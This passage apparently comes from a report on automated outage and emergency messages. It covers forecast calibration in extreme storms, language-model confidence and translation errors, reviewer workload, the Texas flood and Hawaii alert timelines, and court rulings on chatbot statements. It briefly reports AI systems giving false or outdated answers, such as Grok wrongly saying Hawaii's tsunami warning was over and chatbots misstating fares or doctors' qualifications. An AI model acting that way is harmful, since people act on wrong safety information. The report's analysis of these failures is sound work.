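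A planner who relied on the flat forecast would underestimate the repair work. If 95% of customers lose power instead of 58%, and the repairs grow in proportion, a job planned for three days takes nearly five.

Another type, a generalised additive model, fits smooth curves to the data, and its forecasts have no upper limit. For 76 of the 382 cities held back for testing, it predicted more customers without power than the city had, on average 5.2 times as many. For Rockleigh, New Jersey, which has 106 customers, it predicted 16 times that number. A utility could cap the forecast at 100% of customers, but that would conflict with the assumptions behind the model's uncertainty estimate.

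The estimates of uncertainty were no better in extreme conditions. Almost everyone loses power in a catastrophic wind and almost nobody does in still air, so a forecast should be nearly certain in both cases. But for Jersey City, the additive model's standard deviation grew from 2 percentage points at about 90 mph to 30 points at about 155 mph. A version of the random forest that predicts ranges had a standard deviation of 45 points in the strongest winds and 66 points with no wind. Percentages between 0 and 100 can't have a standard deviation above 50. The researchers got 66 by fitting a bell curve to the model's percentiles, and a bell curve is a poor fit for a share of customers.

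These errors are towards too much doubt, so the cases would at least go to a person. The opposite happened with Isaias in New Jersey, where the random forest underestimated the damage in the worst-hit cities. Gusts were only about 80 mph, yet 60% of customers lost power in 213 of the state's 565 cities. An escalation trigger based on wind speed alone might not have sent the storm's forecasts to a person.

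The models also had an easier test than a utility would face. The test cities came from the same three hurricanes as the rest of the data, and one of the seven inputs was the rainfall in the week after the storm. A utility forecasting on the first night would have to predict that rain too.

### Why calibration from ordinary days may not carry over

Like the conformal ranges described earlier, calibrated scores can be right on average but wrong in extreme storms, because most past outages were ordinary. The next table uses invented numbers for 1,000 claims that a utility gave 80% confidence.

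| Type of event | Claims given 80% | Came true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outages | 970 | 791 | 81.5% |
| Extreme storms | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The software would hedge all 30 claims made in extreme storms. Under the loss values used for the confidence bands, the average loss per hedged message would be 2 + 0.7 × 20 = 16. The average for review would be 6.5 if reviewers could still keep their error rate to 5% in such a storm.

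The score can stay at 80% because nothing the software measures has changed. A tree on a line looks the same in the outage system whether a crew can leave at once or must wait until morning for the flood to go down. If the model has no input for closed roads, it will match the fault to past repairs on open ones. Data from more ordinary outages won't fix this, because it makes the utility more certain of the 81.5% but adds nothing to the second row.

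A separate correction for extreme storms would help, but 30 claims might come from only two storms, so the utility might apply a correction learned from a flood to an ice storm. With so few storms to learn from, a rule that sends every major storm to staff, as Duke Energy Florida does, is safer than a corrected score.

### Confidence figures from language models

An outage model calculates its confidence from past outcomes. A language model can write "95% confident" as part of its answer without any such calculation, and the figure may not match how often such answers are right.

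In *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting*, Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto (2026) gave Gemma 2, a small open language model, posts about six earthquakes between 2014 and 2021, along with USGS estimates of the shaking and its impact. The model rated how plausible each post was from 1 to 5, then gave its confidence in that rating from 0 to 100. It did this three times per post, with different amounts of randomness, and the researchers averaged the results.

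Many of the averages were exactly 100%. The entropy of the scores, a measure of their spread, was 0.57 bits for the 2021 Haiti earthquake, about the same as if 87% of the posts fell into one confidence band and 13% into another. A confidence threshold can't separate cases well when most of them have nearly the same score.

Douglas and colleagues take the remaining spread as a sign that the method distinguishes between posts, though random numbers would have been spread more widely still. The study did not assess factual correctness, so it does not show whether the model was right more often when its confidence was higher, or whether its scores are calibrated. The researchers regard the cluster at 100% as typical, and cite a 2023 study by Xiong and colleagues that found language models overconfident when they state their confidence in words. Larger and newer models may do better than Gemma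 2, but a utility would have to test the model it uses on questions with known answers.

Even a calibrated confidence score could mislead in an unusual event, because it describes the model's rating and not the post. In March 2025, a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Myanmar brought down a high-rise in Bangkok, although the city had little other structural damage. Douglas and colleagues point out that a report of the collapse might have looked implausible beside regional impact estimates. Software that discarded posts it confidently rated implausible could lose a report as important as this one. The researchers suggest that people should look at such posts.

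Asking a model the same question several times can expose some errors. In July 2025, Grok falsely told one user that Hawaii's tsunami warning was over, then gave another user the correct answer four minutes later, so a few repeated queries might have revealed the disagreement. The California fire agency's chatbot, which gave a containment figure that was six days old, would probably have given the same wrong number every time. Repeated answers from one model rely on the same data, so they can share an error, much as the three Nevada stations shared a communications fault.

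### When the message loses the forecast's hedge

A language model can turn a sound forecast into a promise by rewording it. If it shortens "Power will probably be back by 10 pm (80% chance)" to "Power will be back by 10 pm", the expected loss rises from 6 to 10, which is more than the expected loss from sending the case to a person. The confidence score can't reveal this error because the software calculated the score before the model reworded the forecast.

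Wording can also make a forecast sound less certain than it is. "Power may be back by 10 pm" makes an 80% chance sound like an even one, and a family might pay for a hotel it doesn't need. When translated into Spanish, "Power should be back" can become "*debe volver*", which a reader may take to mean that it must come back.

No study seems to have measured how often this happens to outage texts. The closest evidence is a study of urgency ratings, *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026). The researchers wrote 100 short disaster scenarios with a chatbot's help and used software to translate them into 29 languages. A small language model, Llama 3.2, then rated the urgency of each version on a six-step scale from "Not Urgent" to "Critical".

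| Language | Major gas leak, evacuation needed | Strong winds, minor damage possible |
|---|---|---|
| English | Critical | High |
| Spanish | High | Critical |
| Indonesian | Critical | Low |
| Chinese | Medium | Not Urgent |
| Marathi | Low | Medium |
| Amharic | Not Urgent | No valid rating |

In Spanish and Marathi, the model rated a threat of minor wind damage as more urgent than a major gas leak. Native speakers of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi rated the scenarios in both English and their own language, and they were much more consistent than the model. However, there were only two speakers for each language, and none was a crisis professional.

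Translation caused some of the errors. The Chinese version of the gas leak reads more like a leak of "atmosphere", and the Marathi version of the wind scenario, as printed, leaves out the request for help with loose objects. Other errors must come from the rating model, which rated minor wind damage "High" even in English. The results show that a translated message can look finished even when it has lost part of its content. But the study used synthetic text and small models, so it doesn't show how often a leading system would make such mistakes.

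The same researchers found that translation software is worse at translating from English than into it, and translating from English is what an emergency agency needs most. On health texts from the Covid-19 pandemic, the most consistent system scored an average of 41 out of 100 when translating into English and 32 when translating from it. No system scored above 17 when translating from English into Tigrinya, which is spoken in Ethiopia and Eritrea. The researchers treat any score below 20 as a substantial loss of information. An agency using such software may be able to understand a resident's message but not send a reliable reply.

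A utility can avoid much of this by not using a language model to write the forecast. People write and translate the sentence "There is an [80]% chance that your power will be back by [10 pm]" in advance, and ordinary software fills in the two figures. A language model can still write the rest of the message.

### Tests to run before the next storm

The most direct test is to check calibration on past extreme events alone. The utility removes one major storm from the training data, retrains the model, and has it forecast that storm using only what was known at the time. It repeats this for every other major storm. Suppose that in six storms, the shares of "80%" claims that came true were 84%, 81%, 79%, 76%, 45% and 31%. The average is 66%, but four storms were close to 80% and two were far below it. If floods had closed the roads in those two storms, the utility should add closed roads to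 its escalation triggers, which would do more good than lowering every score by 14 points.

Six storms are too few to establish a reliable rate, and the forecast may fail in a new way in the seventh. The utility can cover more possibilities by corrupting the data from an ordinary outage and checking whether confidence falls or a trigger fires. It can base these tests on past failures. In 2017, researchers corrected the location of a 1925 earthquake in a database, and USGS's system mistakenly sent out an alert for a new magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Los Angeles, dated 2025 (Route Fifty, *Automation error sends tremors through California*, 2017). A check for future dates would have stopped the alert.

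| Corruption | Past failure of this kind | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Garble all data from one link | ShakeAlert, December 2025 | Treat the readings as one source |
| Resend an old record as new | USGS, 2017 | Reject the impossible date |
| Shift the clock by seven hours | MyShake drill sent at 3:19 am, 2023 | Block the message and alert staff |
| Freeze a data feed | California fire chatbot, 2025 | Escalate because the data are old |

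Tests should combine faults, because ShakeAlert's false alert of December 2025 involved a communications failure, a broken instrument and local noise together. A list of 20 faults contains 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, which software can test overnight. The tests should also include real extreme events, since a system could pass every corruption test by never sending anything. Any new ShakeAlert filter should block the December alert and still let through the real earthquake of April 2026.

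The last test compares the probability in the forecast with the wording of the message sent. For the noon outage, the forecast is an 80% chance that a customer's power will be back by 10 pm, and a draft could misstate this in several ways.

| Draft | Fault |
|---|---|
| "Power will be back by 10 pm." | Leaves out the 20% chance of a later return |
| "Power may be back by 10 pm." | Makes a likely return sound doubtful |
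| "80% chance of power by 6 pm." | Gives the wrong time; the chance by 6 pm is 50% |
| "80% of homes will have power by 10 pm." | Turns one customer's chance into a share of homes |

A script that looks for "80%" and "10 pm" would catch all of these except the sentence about homes, so people also need to read a sample. If one message in a hundred has a fault, they would have to read about 300 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

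To check a translation, the utility can ask native speakers who haven't seen the English how likely they think it is that power will be back by 10 pm. If English readers answer about 80% and Spanish readers about 95%, the Spanish version conveys too little uncertainty, even if every word is a defensible translation.

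## Whether people can take over in time and improve the message

A utility that doesn't trust its confidence scores during a flood can hand every flood message over to a person. That helps only if the person is free, decides before customers have to act, and makes a better decision than the software would.

### Seconds, minutes and hours

| Hazard | Usual time to act | What a person can do in that time |
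|---|---|---|
| Earthquake shaking | Seconds | Nothing beyond the thresholds and wording chosen beforehand |
| Flash flood | Minutes to an hour or two | Send or approve a message written in advance |
| Power cut | Hours | Phone the crew, have someone inspect the line, choose another time |

In the noon outage, the doubtful forecast reaches a dispatcher at 3:10 pm and the next text is due at 5 pm, so a 20-minute check takes less than a fifth of the available time. In the July 2025 flood in Kerrville, Texas, the river reached flood stage only 26 minutes after the first flash flood warning arrived on people's phones, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service’s Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026). Delaying that warning for a 20-minute check would have left people six minutes before flood stage.

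The harm from a delay also depends on what the message is for. When Kerr County flooded again in July 2026, the sheriff held back a press release to check a report of two more bodies. According to The Kerr County Lead's *Officials* (2026), the check took about four hours and searchers found nothing. Waiting was sensible because nobody needed a casualty count to reach safety, but the same delay could be disastrous for an evacuation order.

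### The county alert in the 2025 Texas flood

The best-known example of an alert that waited for approval comes from Kerr County, where the 2025 flood killed 117 people. In radio recordings reviewed by CBS News, a firefighter asks whether the county can use CodeRED, its mass phone alert system, to tell people in Hunt to find higher ground or stay home. The dispatcher replies that a supervisor has to approve it.

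| Time on 4 July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:14 am | Weather service sends a flash flood warning to phones in areas including Hunt |
| About 3 am | River reaches flood stage at Hunt |
| 4:03 am | Weather service sends a flash flood emergency, its most serious alert, for the river near Hunt |
| 4:22 am | Firefighter asks for a CodeRED alert |
| 4:23 am | Supervisor approves it, according to the sheriff |
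| 5:01 am | County sends it, according to the sheriff |
| 5:10 am | Last reading from the gauge at Hunt: 37.52 feet |
| 5:34 am | First CodeRED alert in the records seen by KSAT |

KSAT's *One month after Hill Country flooding* (2025) describes the legislative hearing where the sheriff gave his times. If they are right, approval took one minute and sending took another 38, so removing the approval step would have saved very little time. Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County officials confirm 40-min lag in response on July 4* (2025) reports the total delay but no finding on its cause. The inspector general's review doesn't explain the delay either, because it covers the weather service, not the county.

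Workload is a plausible cause. The sheriff testified that two dispatchers handled more than 600 calls in the first few hours, according to Ligon, a reporter who covered the hearing. If "a few" means three, each dispatcher took a call every 36 seconds on average. A county that relies on its dispatchers to send alerts needs at least one person who isn't also answering the phones.

The weather service's forecasters had trouble reaching people too. There was no river gauge upstream of Hunt on the South Fork, so from about 3:38 am they phoned the sheriff's office and the county's emergency management coordinator to find out what was happening there. Nobody answered, so they relied on radar and rain gauges to issue the 4:03 am emergency alert. They reached the sheriff's office at 4:32 and the coordinator at 6:19. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the coordinator and the head of county emergency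 management later testified they woke only when other officials tried to reach them. If the forecasters had needed the coordinator's approval, the alert would have gone out more than two hours late.

The forecast office had also helped by deciding in advance to label all its flash flood warnings above the lowest level, which doesn't go to phones, because floods in its area rise so fast. But river flood warnings don't go to phones at any level. The one for Kerrville was issued at 3:33 am, two hours before the flash flood warning that finally sounded on phones there.

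In the July 2026 flood, the county sent 59 phone alerts, starting at 1:36 am, and a commissioner said the system worked as designed. This is the officials' own account, and their task was easier because they had watched neighbouring areas flood for two days and had already opened a command post. The people who could send an alert were therefore at work when one was needed.

### Thirty-eight minutes to correct a false alert

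Corrections can also be late. Hawaii's emergency agency sent its false missile alert at 8:07 am on 13 January 2018, during a drill. The Federal Communications Commission's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* found that the state agency took 13 minutes to deny the threat on social media and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system.

Most of that time passed after the agency had discovered the mistake. The agency told the governor at 8:09 that the alert was false, according to MPR News (2018). He didn't pass on the agency's denial until 8:24, and blamed the delay on not knowing his Twitter password.

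The drill that led to Hawaii's false missile alert made the error more likely, because its recording included both "EXERCISE EXERCISE EXERCISE" and the words of a real alert, "THIS IS NOT A DRILL", according to FCC testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee. The FCC concluded in its final report, quoted in NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*, that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the slow correction.

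Requiring a second person's approval might have stopped the false alert, but requiring it for the correction too would have prolonged the alarm. An agency can write its retraction beforehand and let whoever is on duty send it to the phones that received the alert. That person only needs to confirm first that the alert was false, because cancelling a real warning could do more harm than leaving a false one in place.

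### Two reviewers and 240 cases an hour

A power cut leaves more time for each message but can produce far more messages. Suppose a utility sends 100 messages an hour on an ordinary day and escalates 5% of them. Two people who take ten minutes per case can review 12 an hour, which is enough for those five. In a storm, the utility sends 600 an hour and escalates 40%, so 240 need review each hour. It would need 40 reviewers to keep up. With two, the queue grows by 228 cases an hour, and a case that arrives at the end of the first hour waits 19 hours.

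Long waits start well before the reviewers reach their limit. Two people who take ten minutes per case on average can in theory handle 12 cases an hour. If cases arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average wait is about two minutes at five cases an hour and about 53 minutes at 11. In Bartolucci and Vivo's (2026) model of a review team, in *Queue & AI*, the average wait includes the factor ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the team spends working. The factor is 0.7 when the team is busy 42% of the time and 11 when it is busy 92% of the time.

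Waiting adds to the cost of review. In the cost bands worked out earlier, the reviewer's time counts as 4 units. A case with 22 others ahead of it waits an hour and 50 minutes. If each hour of delay adds 6 units per message, that wait adds 11 units and brings the total to 15. In the storm, the queue reaches 22 cases in about six minutes.

If reviewers are still wrong 5% of the time, the expected loss from review rises from 6.5 to 17.5. The expected loss from a hedged message is 2 + 20(1 − p), where p is the forecast confidence. Review is therefore the better choice only when confidence is below about 0.23, compared with about 0.78 on an ordinary day.

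In the noon outage, this changes how the software handles "by 6 pm", which has a 50% chance of being right. The claim used to go to a person, but a hedged message now has an expected loss of 12, compared with 17.5 for review. Review would still have an expected loss of 15 if the reviewer never made a mistake. The utility would therefore send a message that is wrong in half of such storms, and it couldn't honestly put "probably" in it. The software should first try a later time. "By 10 pm" has an expected loss of 6 when hedged and needs no reviewer.

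### Thresholds that follow the queue

In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) derive a rule for moving the threshold as the queue changes. Under this rule, the system escalates a case when the expected cost of automating it is at least the cost of review plus the cost of the extra congestion. As the backlog grows, the congestion cost rises, so the system sends fewer cases to people.

A storm can also make the software less reliable, which is a reason to send people more cases. But if the problem is likely to last, the utility must also save reviewers' time for later cases. Wang and Rachev prove that the system should then hand cases over more readily if the added risk of error outweighs the added congestion. A utility that adjusts its threshold only for the backlog would automate more messages as their confidence scores became less reliable.

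No threshold can make up for too few reviewers. Suppose 3% of the 600 messages concern ventilators, live cables or other subjects that must always go to a person. That makes 18 an hour, but two people can review only 12, so either the queue keeps growing or some of those messages go out unreviewed. The utility needs at least four reviewers for these messages alone, because three could handle exactly 18 an hour and would never clear a backlog after a busy spell.

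The period over which a utility limits its reviewers' workload also matters. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) limits each reviewer's long-run workload. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets a limit for each batch of cases, because work that is balanced over a month can still be uneven from day to day. For emergencies, even a day is too long. Two reviewers working around the clock can handle 288 cases a day, so the 240 from one storm hour would fit within a daily limit, but the last would wait 19 hours.

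*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for deciding when to defer to experts. It takes account of the cases already waiting while it learns how reliable its confidence scores are. The researchers tested it with language models answering maths and medical questions. On the medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts kept up, but was essential for keeping losses low when they fell behind. The researchers assume that experts always give the right answer, which is optimistic for a dispatcher who can't reach a crew.

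### What to do with cases nobody has time to review

The utility can make one decision for a whole area instead of many small ones, as Florida's utilities do after hurricanes. If the 240 cases come from eight districts, two people can make the eight decisions in 40 minutes, spending ten minutes on each. Each decision may take longer than that, but the person making it can read the damage reports once for about 30 cases.

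The system can also send a holding message, which makes no forecast that could be wrong but gives customers no time to plan around. Suppose this does 8 units of harm. It is then better than a hedged message when 2 + 20(1 − p) is above 8, or when confidence is below 70%. For those cases, review is better still on an ordinary day, at 6.5 units, but the holding message is the best choice in the storm.

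The utility has to choose the order in which people review the cases that still go to them. Starting with the lowest-confidence forecasts makes sense only if every wrong message would do the same harm. Suppose one fault has cut off 300 homes and its forecast restoration time has 70% confidence, while another has cut off four homes and its forecast has 10% confidence. Review lowers the expected loss per home from 8 to 2.5 units for the large fault and from 20 to 2.5 for the small one. This saves 1,650 units on the large fault and 70 on the small one, before counting the reviewer's time, so the large fault should come first. Messages about immediate danger should go ahead of both.

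Calling in more staff helps if they arrive before the peak. At the forecast office for Kerr County, two lead meteorologists were on duty from 2 am to 7 am on the night of the flood. One of them called in more colleagues at about 6:15 am, over an hour after the last reading at Hunt, and the office had seven meteorologists by 10 am. Both leads said that two people had been enough overnight. The regional river forecast centre had started working 24 hours a day the previous afternoon because of the rain forecast. This is the better model for a utility that expects a surge of cases.

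### What human forecasters add

Some of the best evidence on whether people improve automated forecasts comes from flood forecasting. Eos' *Keeping Humans in the Loop Improves Flood Forecasting* distinguishes forecasters "in the loop", who interpret and adjust the forecasts, from forecasters "over the loop", who supervise automated forecasts and intervene only if necessary, as people do under escalation.

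According to Eos, Tran and colleagues compared machine learning models with real forecasts from the California Nevada River Forecast Center, where forecasters work with a traditional river model. The comparison covered 50 locations from 2012 to 2022 and forecasts from one to 96 hours ahead. The centre's forecasts were generally better at predicting river flow and flood peaks, especially further ahead, although the machine learning models could do better at very short range. According to the abstract of *The value of forecasters in the loop*, the centre did better even when the models used the observed weather and the centre's forecasters had only biased weather forecasts.

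That is strong evidence for the centre's whole system, but it doesn't isolate the forecasters' contribution, because the two sides used different river models as well as different amounts of human judgement. A cleaner test would compare the centre's own model output before and after a forecaster adjusted it.

*Knowledge‐Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting* compared a different machine learning model with the US National Weather Service's human-guided forecasts and found the opposite pattern. The human-guided forecasts were more accurate for the first 12 to 18 hours, and the model was significantly better after that. Both studies favour human involvement for forecasts several hours ahead, the range that matters in the noon outage. But a dispatcher may never have seen a storm break this particular line, whereas a river forecaster can use years of experience with the same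 river.

Neither study tested people who step in only occasionally. They might do worse than the California forecasters, because they spend less time with the data and see mainly the cases that are hard for the software. Pagano, Pappenberger and colleagues noted in *Automation and human expertise in operational river forecasting* that research on river forecasting had barely addressed the roles of automation and expertise, although meteorologists had discussed them for decades.

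Keeping people in the loop also has a drawback. *The OverTheLoop Streamflow Forecast Demonstration Project*, from the US atmospheric research organisation UCAR, points out that many newer data sources and methods don't fit with forecasting by hand. For example, nobody has time to adjust every run of an ensemble forecast, which runs a model many times with slightly different inputs to show how uncertain the result is.

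The same conflict arises when a dispatcher overrides a restoration time. Suppose the dispatcher learns of a broken pole and changes "by 10 pm" to "by midnight". The noon forecast gave about an 85% chance of restoration by midnight, but it did not account for the broken pole, so the new message has no valid percentage. It would be better if the dispatcher entered "broken pole" and the software recalculated all the chances.

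### Reviewers who approve the draft

A reviewer who accepts whatever the software proposes may add nothing. The emergency manager on the Gulf Coast who published a chatbot's inaccurate wind graphic is one example, but a single case can't show how often this happens. Wang and Rachev cite research by Fügener and colleagues (2021) in which seeing the software's confidence score sometimes biased people's decisions. But dispatchers use the score to judge how urgently to check, so instead of hiding it, a utility could ask for the dispatcher's own estimate before revealing it.

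Workload can produce the same result even if reviewers don't overtrust the software. Bartolucci and Vivo use a mathematical model to show that a congested team is most efficient when it checks fewer drafts and spends less time on each. They did not observe real reviewers.

Their formula for the errors that survive a review implies that a shorter check could miss many more of them. Suppose 20% of drafts are wrong, a ten-minute review reduces this to 5%, and even an unlimited review would leave 2% wrong. A five-minute review then leaves about 9% wrong and a two-minute review about 15%. If the two reviewers spent only two minutes on each case, they could handle 60 an hour instead of 12, but that is still far short of 240, and most of the errors would get through.

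Errors that the dispatcher misses also create more work. Suppose a dispatcher takes 12 minutes to write a message unaided and six minutes to check a draft, but one checked draft in ten still contains an error that leads to 90 minutes of phone calls and corrections. Each draft then takes an average of 6 + 9 = 15 minutes, three more than writing the message unaided, even though nine drafts in ten save time.

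A utility can test its reviewers by adding drafts with known faults to their queue, as long as it blocks these drafts from reaching customers. If a team catches 30 out of 50, its true catch rate is probably between about 46% and 74%. The team's approval rate is much less informative, since a team might approve 98% of drafts because almost all of them are correct.

### False alerts that people sent

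People also cause false alerts, sometimes partly because their tools are faulty. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, staff sent an evacuation warning meant for the area near one fire, and phones throughout a county of nearly 10 million people received it. The alert software appears to have passed on the area's boundary incorrectly. A supervisor who checked only the wording would not have caught the error. Before an alert goes out, a person or a simple automatic check has to compare the area it will cover with the area the sender chose.

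Denver sent three accidental alerts in six months, including one that set off its tornado sirens. CBS Colorado's *Denver making changes to its emergency alert systems after sounding false alarms* reports that public safety notifications now need additional approval, and only the emergency management office can send citywide alerts. The city will sound its sirens for weather only after a National Weather Service warning, and staff will get more training.

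These measures should reduce accidents, but extra approvals could delay real alerts. Suppose a city has two approvers, each of whom answers within five minutes 90% of the time. If the city needs both approvals, it will get them within five minutes only 81% of the time, compared with 99% if either is enough. These figures assume that the approvers' absences are unrelated, which is doubtful at night, when both may be asleep. The siren rule avoids this problem because it relies on forecasters who are already on duty all night.

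### Records that would settle the question

To find out whether its reviewers help, a utility could keep both the software's draft and the message that went out. The following figures are invented.

| | Escalated | Not escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 200 | 800 |
| Software's draft was right | 50% | 92% |
| Message sent was right | 80% | 92% |
| Typical delay | 25 minutes | None |

People raised the share of correct messages from 50% to 80% in the cases they received. These cases were harder than the ones left to software, so the software's 92% share of correct messages doesn't show that people do worse. The utility can make these comparisons because it eventually learns when the power came back, whether or not anyone reviewed the message. The system that Saketos and colleagues studied receives the right answer only for cases that an expert has reviewed, so it could keep repeating a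 type of mistake in automated cases without anyone noticing.

Some of the gain may come just from choosing later times, which software can do without help. The utility should therefore also compare the reviewers' messages with the time by which the software gave an 80% chance of restoration, and penalise both for needlessly late times. It also has to weigh the gain against the 25-minute delay.

To test whether people improve the messages, the utility can randomly choose which cases near the threshold go to a person. If 75% of the software's messages are right, detecting an improvement to 85% takes about 250 cases in each group, and more if many come from the same storm.

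The log should record separately when a case arrived, when someone opened it, when they approved the message and when the system sent it. If approval is slow, the team needs more approvers or fewer approval steps. A long gap after approval points to overworked staff or a fault in the sending system. In Kerr County, such a log would show whether the alert went out at 5:01 or 5:34, and what delayed it after the supervisor approved it.

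## Who answers for an automated message that proves wrong

A log can show whether a wrong message came from the forecast, the template or the person who approved it, but this makes little difference to the customer. Courts in Canada and Germany have, since 2024, held companies responsible for what their software wrote. If a court or regulator penalises wrong estimates, a utility may improve its estimates or simply publish fewer.

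### The airline chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt booked flights both ways and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay.

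Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided the case for British Columbia's small claims tribunal. He treated it as negligent misrepresentation, for which a claimant has to prove five things:

- the company owed the claimant a duty of care
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading
- it made the statement negligently
- the claimant reasonably relied on it
- the reliance caused a loss

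Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity when it was just part of the airline's website. Another page on the site had the correct information, but Rivers found that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48. Rivers awarded the difference of C$650.88 plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

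The airline also relied on the terms of its tariff but never produced them, so the decision leaves open whether a contract term could have protected the airline.

The case concerned a policy that Air Canada knew when the chatbot answered, whereas nobody knows the outcome when a utility sends a forecast. Suppose the fish owner in the noon outage relies on the utility's text and doesn't buy a battery pump. The power returns at 11 pm, and the owner loses $200 worth of fish. If the text read "Power will be back at 6 pm", the owner could argue that it was misleading when it was sent, because the utility's own forecast gave only a 50% chance of power by then. If it read "80% chance by 10 pm", the statement may have been accurate even though the power came back later.

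To defend the 80%, the utility would need records showing that its forecasts were well calibrated. The stored forecast would help its defense if the message had reported it honestly, but would hurt if the message had turned it into a promise. Rivers did not have to consider any of this, so it is an inference from the five requirements and not settled law.

The legal commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada: A Misrepresentation by an AI Chatbot* (2024) describes the decision as incremental, because earlier law had focused on people's liability for their pre-programmed tools. Software that inserts a restoration time into a template is such a tool, so a utility can't assume that only chatbots expose it to liability.

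### Two German rulings from May 2026

On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in favour of the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW and against a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot had wrongly described its two managing doctors as specialists. The clinic had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that its developer had trained it only on accurate text, and that nobody could have foreseen the error.

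The judges held that the chatbot's answers were the clinic's own conduct. They found that the clinic had enough control over the chatbot because, after the association complained, it had stopped the error with an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter for the German word for a specialist doctor. They added that the clinic should have expected patients to ask about qualifications and made sure before launch that the chatbot would answer correctly. By the same reasoning, a utility should expect customers to ask when their power will be back. The judges left open whether the result would differ if a user had provoked the false answer with a leading question.

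Sixteen days later, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop associating two publishing companies with scams in its AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results. The summaries connected the publishers with dubious companies, although none of the pages they linked to did so. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges said readers had no reason to check, because the summary was complete in itself and contained no sign that it might be unreliable. They added that the summaries would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

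The Munich judges considered whether a duty to check begins only once somebody reports an error. They didn't have to decide, because the publishers had reported this one in February and Google had still not compared the summary with its sources. A utility therefore has reason to act on the first report of a wrong text rather than wait for the next scheduled update.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the Hamm and Air Canada decisions as early signs that judges will hold chatbot statements to the same standards as static content. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) welcomes the Munich ruling as necessary accountability. But the Hamm and Munich courts ordered companies to stop making false statements, and neither awarded compensation to someone who had relied on one. The Hamm judgment was not final in June 2026 because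 the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). Neither German case involved a forecast, a utility or a warning agency.

### Why a disclaimer is different from a stated probability

A utility that encourages customers to plan around its estimates would have difficulty arguing that they shouldn't have relied on them, even if every text said "All times are estimates and may change." The three companies had the same difficulty with similar arguments. Air Canada pointed to the correct page, Google to its links, and the clinic to the public's knowledge that AI makes mistakes. The Hamm judges thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the clinic would not have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it.

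None of these judges had to decide what a clear warning inside the answer would have changed. Still, a stated probability would probably protect the sender better than a general disclaimer, because it makes the uncertainty part of the claim. A utility that writes "Power will be back at 6 pm. Times may change" makes a firm claim and then asks the customer not to depend on it. If it writes "80% chance of power by 10 pm", it never claims that power will certainly be back by then.

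The percentage has to be right, though. If the utility texts "80% chance by 10 pm" based on old data when the correct figure is 60%, it has given the customer false information about the odds, even if the message says the forecast is uncertain.

An organisation is still responsible for an automated message after a person approves it. Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that it was not liable for information given by its human representatives or its chatbot. Klingebiel, in a contribution to Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), lists human review alongside topic filters and spot checks as a way to keep answers accurate. An organisation should escalate doubtful messages to reduce errors, and should not expect the reviewer to take the blame.

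### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act adds few duties for messages of this kind. Klingebiel notes that from 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) requires companies to tell people when they are communicating with an AI. This would cover a chatbot on the website of the Lithuanian grid operator ESO. It probably doesn't cover a one-way outage text, because the customer isn't conversing with anything and a template filled in by simple arithmetic may not count as AI.

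Article 50 also requires publishers of AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest to disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. An agency that uses a language model to write flood warnings would therefore have to label them or have a person check them.

The Act's requirements for human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and they don't take effect until December 2027 at the earliest. High-risk systems include safety components in the electricity supply and systems that dispatch emergency services. Software that only tells customers when to expect their power back doesn't clearly qualify.

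None of these duties requires a message to state how likely its forecast is to be right. The Munich judges also observed that the Act lets people complain to a supervisory authority, and that this right does not replace their rights under national law. Whether a customer can recover a loss caused by a wrong message still depends mainly on the country.

### How regulators judge restoration estimates

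Courts consider statements that somebody has challenged, but utility regulators can also ask whether a company gave an estimate at all, and how soon. The Connecticut Public Utilities Regulatory Authority's *Investigation into Electric Distribution Companies’ Preparation for and Response to Tropical Storm* (2021) examined how two companies handled Tropical Storm Isaias in August 2020. Their emergency plans called for an estimate for the whole territory within 48 hours after the storm left.

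| | Eversource | United Illuminating |
|---|---|---|
| Towns served | 149 | 17 |
| Estimate for the whole territory | Seven days, published 6 August | Six days, published 6 August |
| Estimates for individual towns | Published from 8 August | The same six days for every town |
| Towns that missed their estimate | 31 | None |
| Authority's finding on estimates | Failed the standard | Met the standard |

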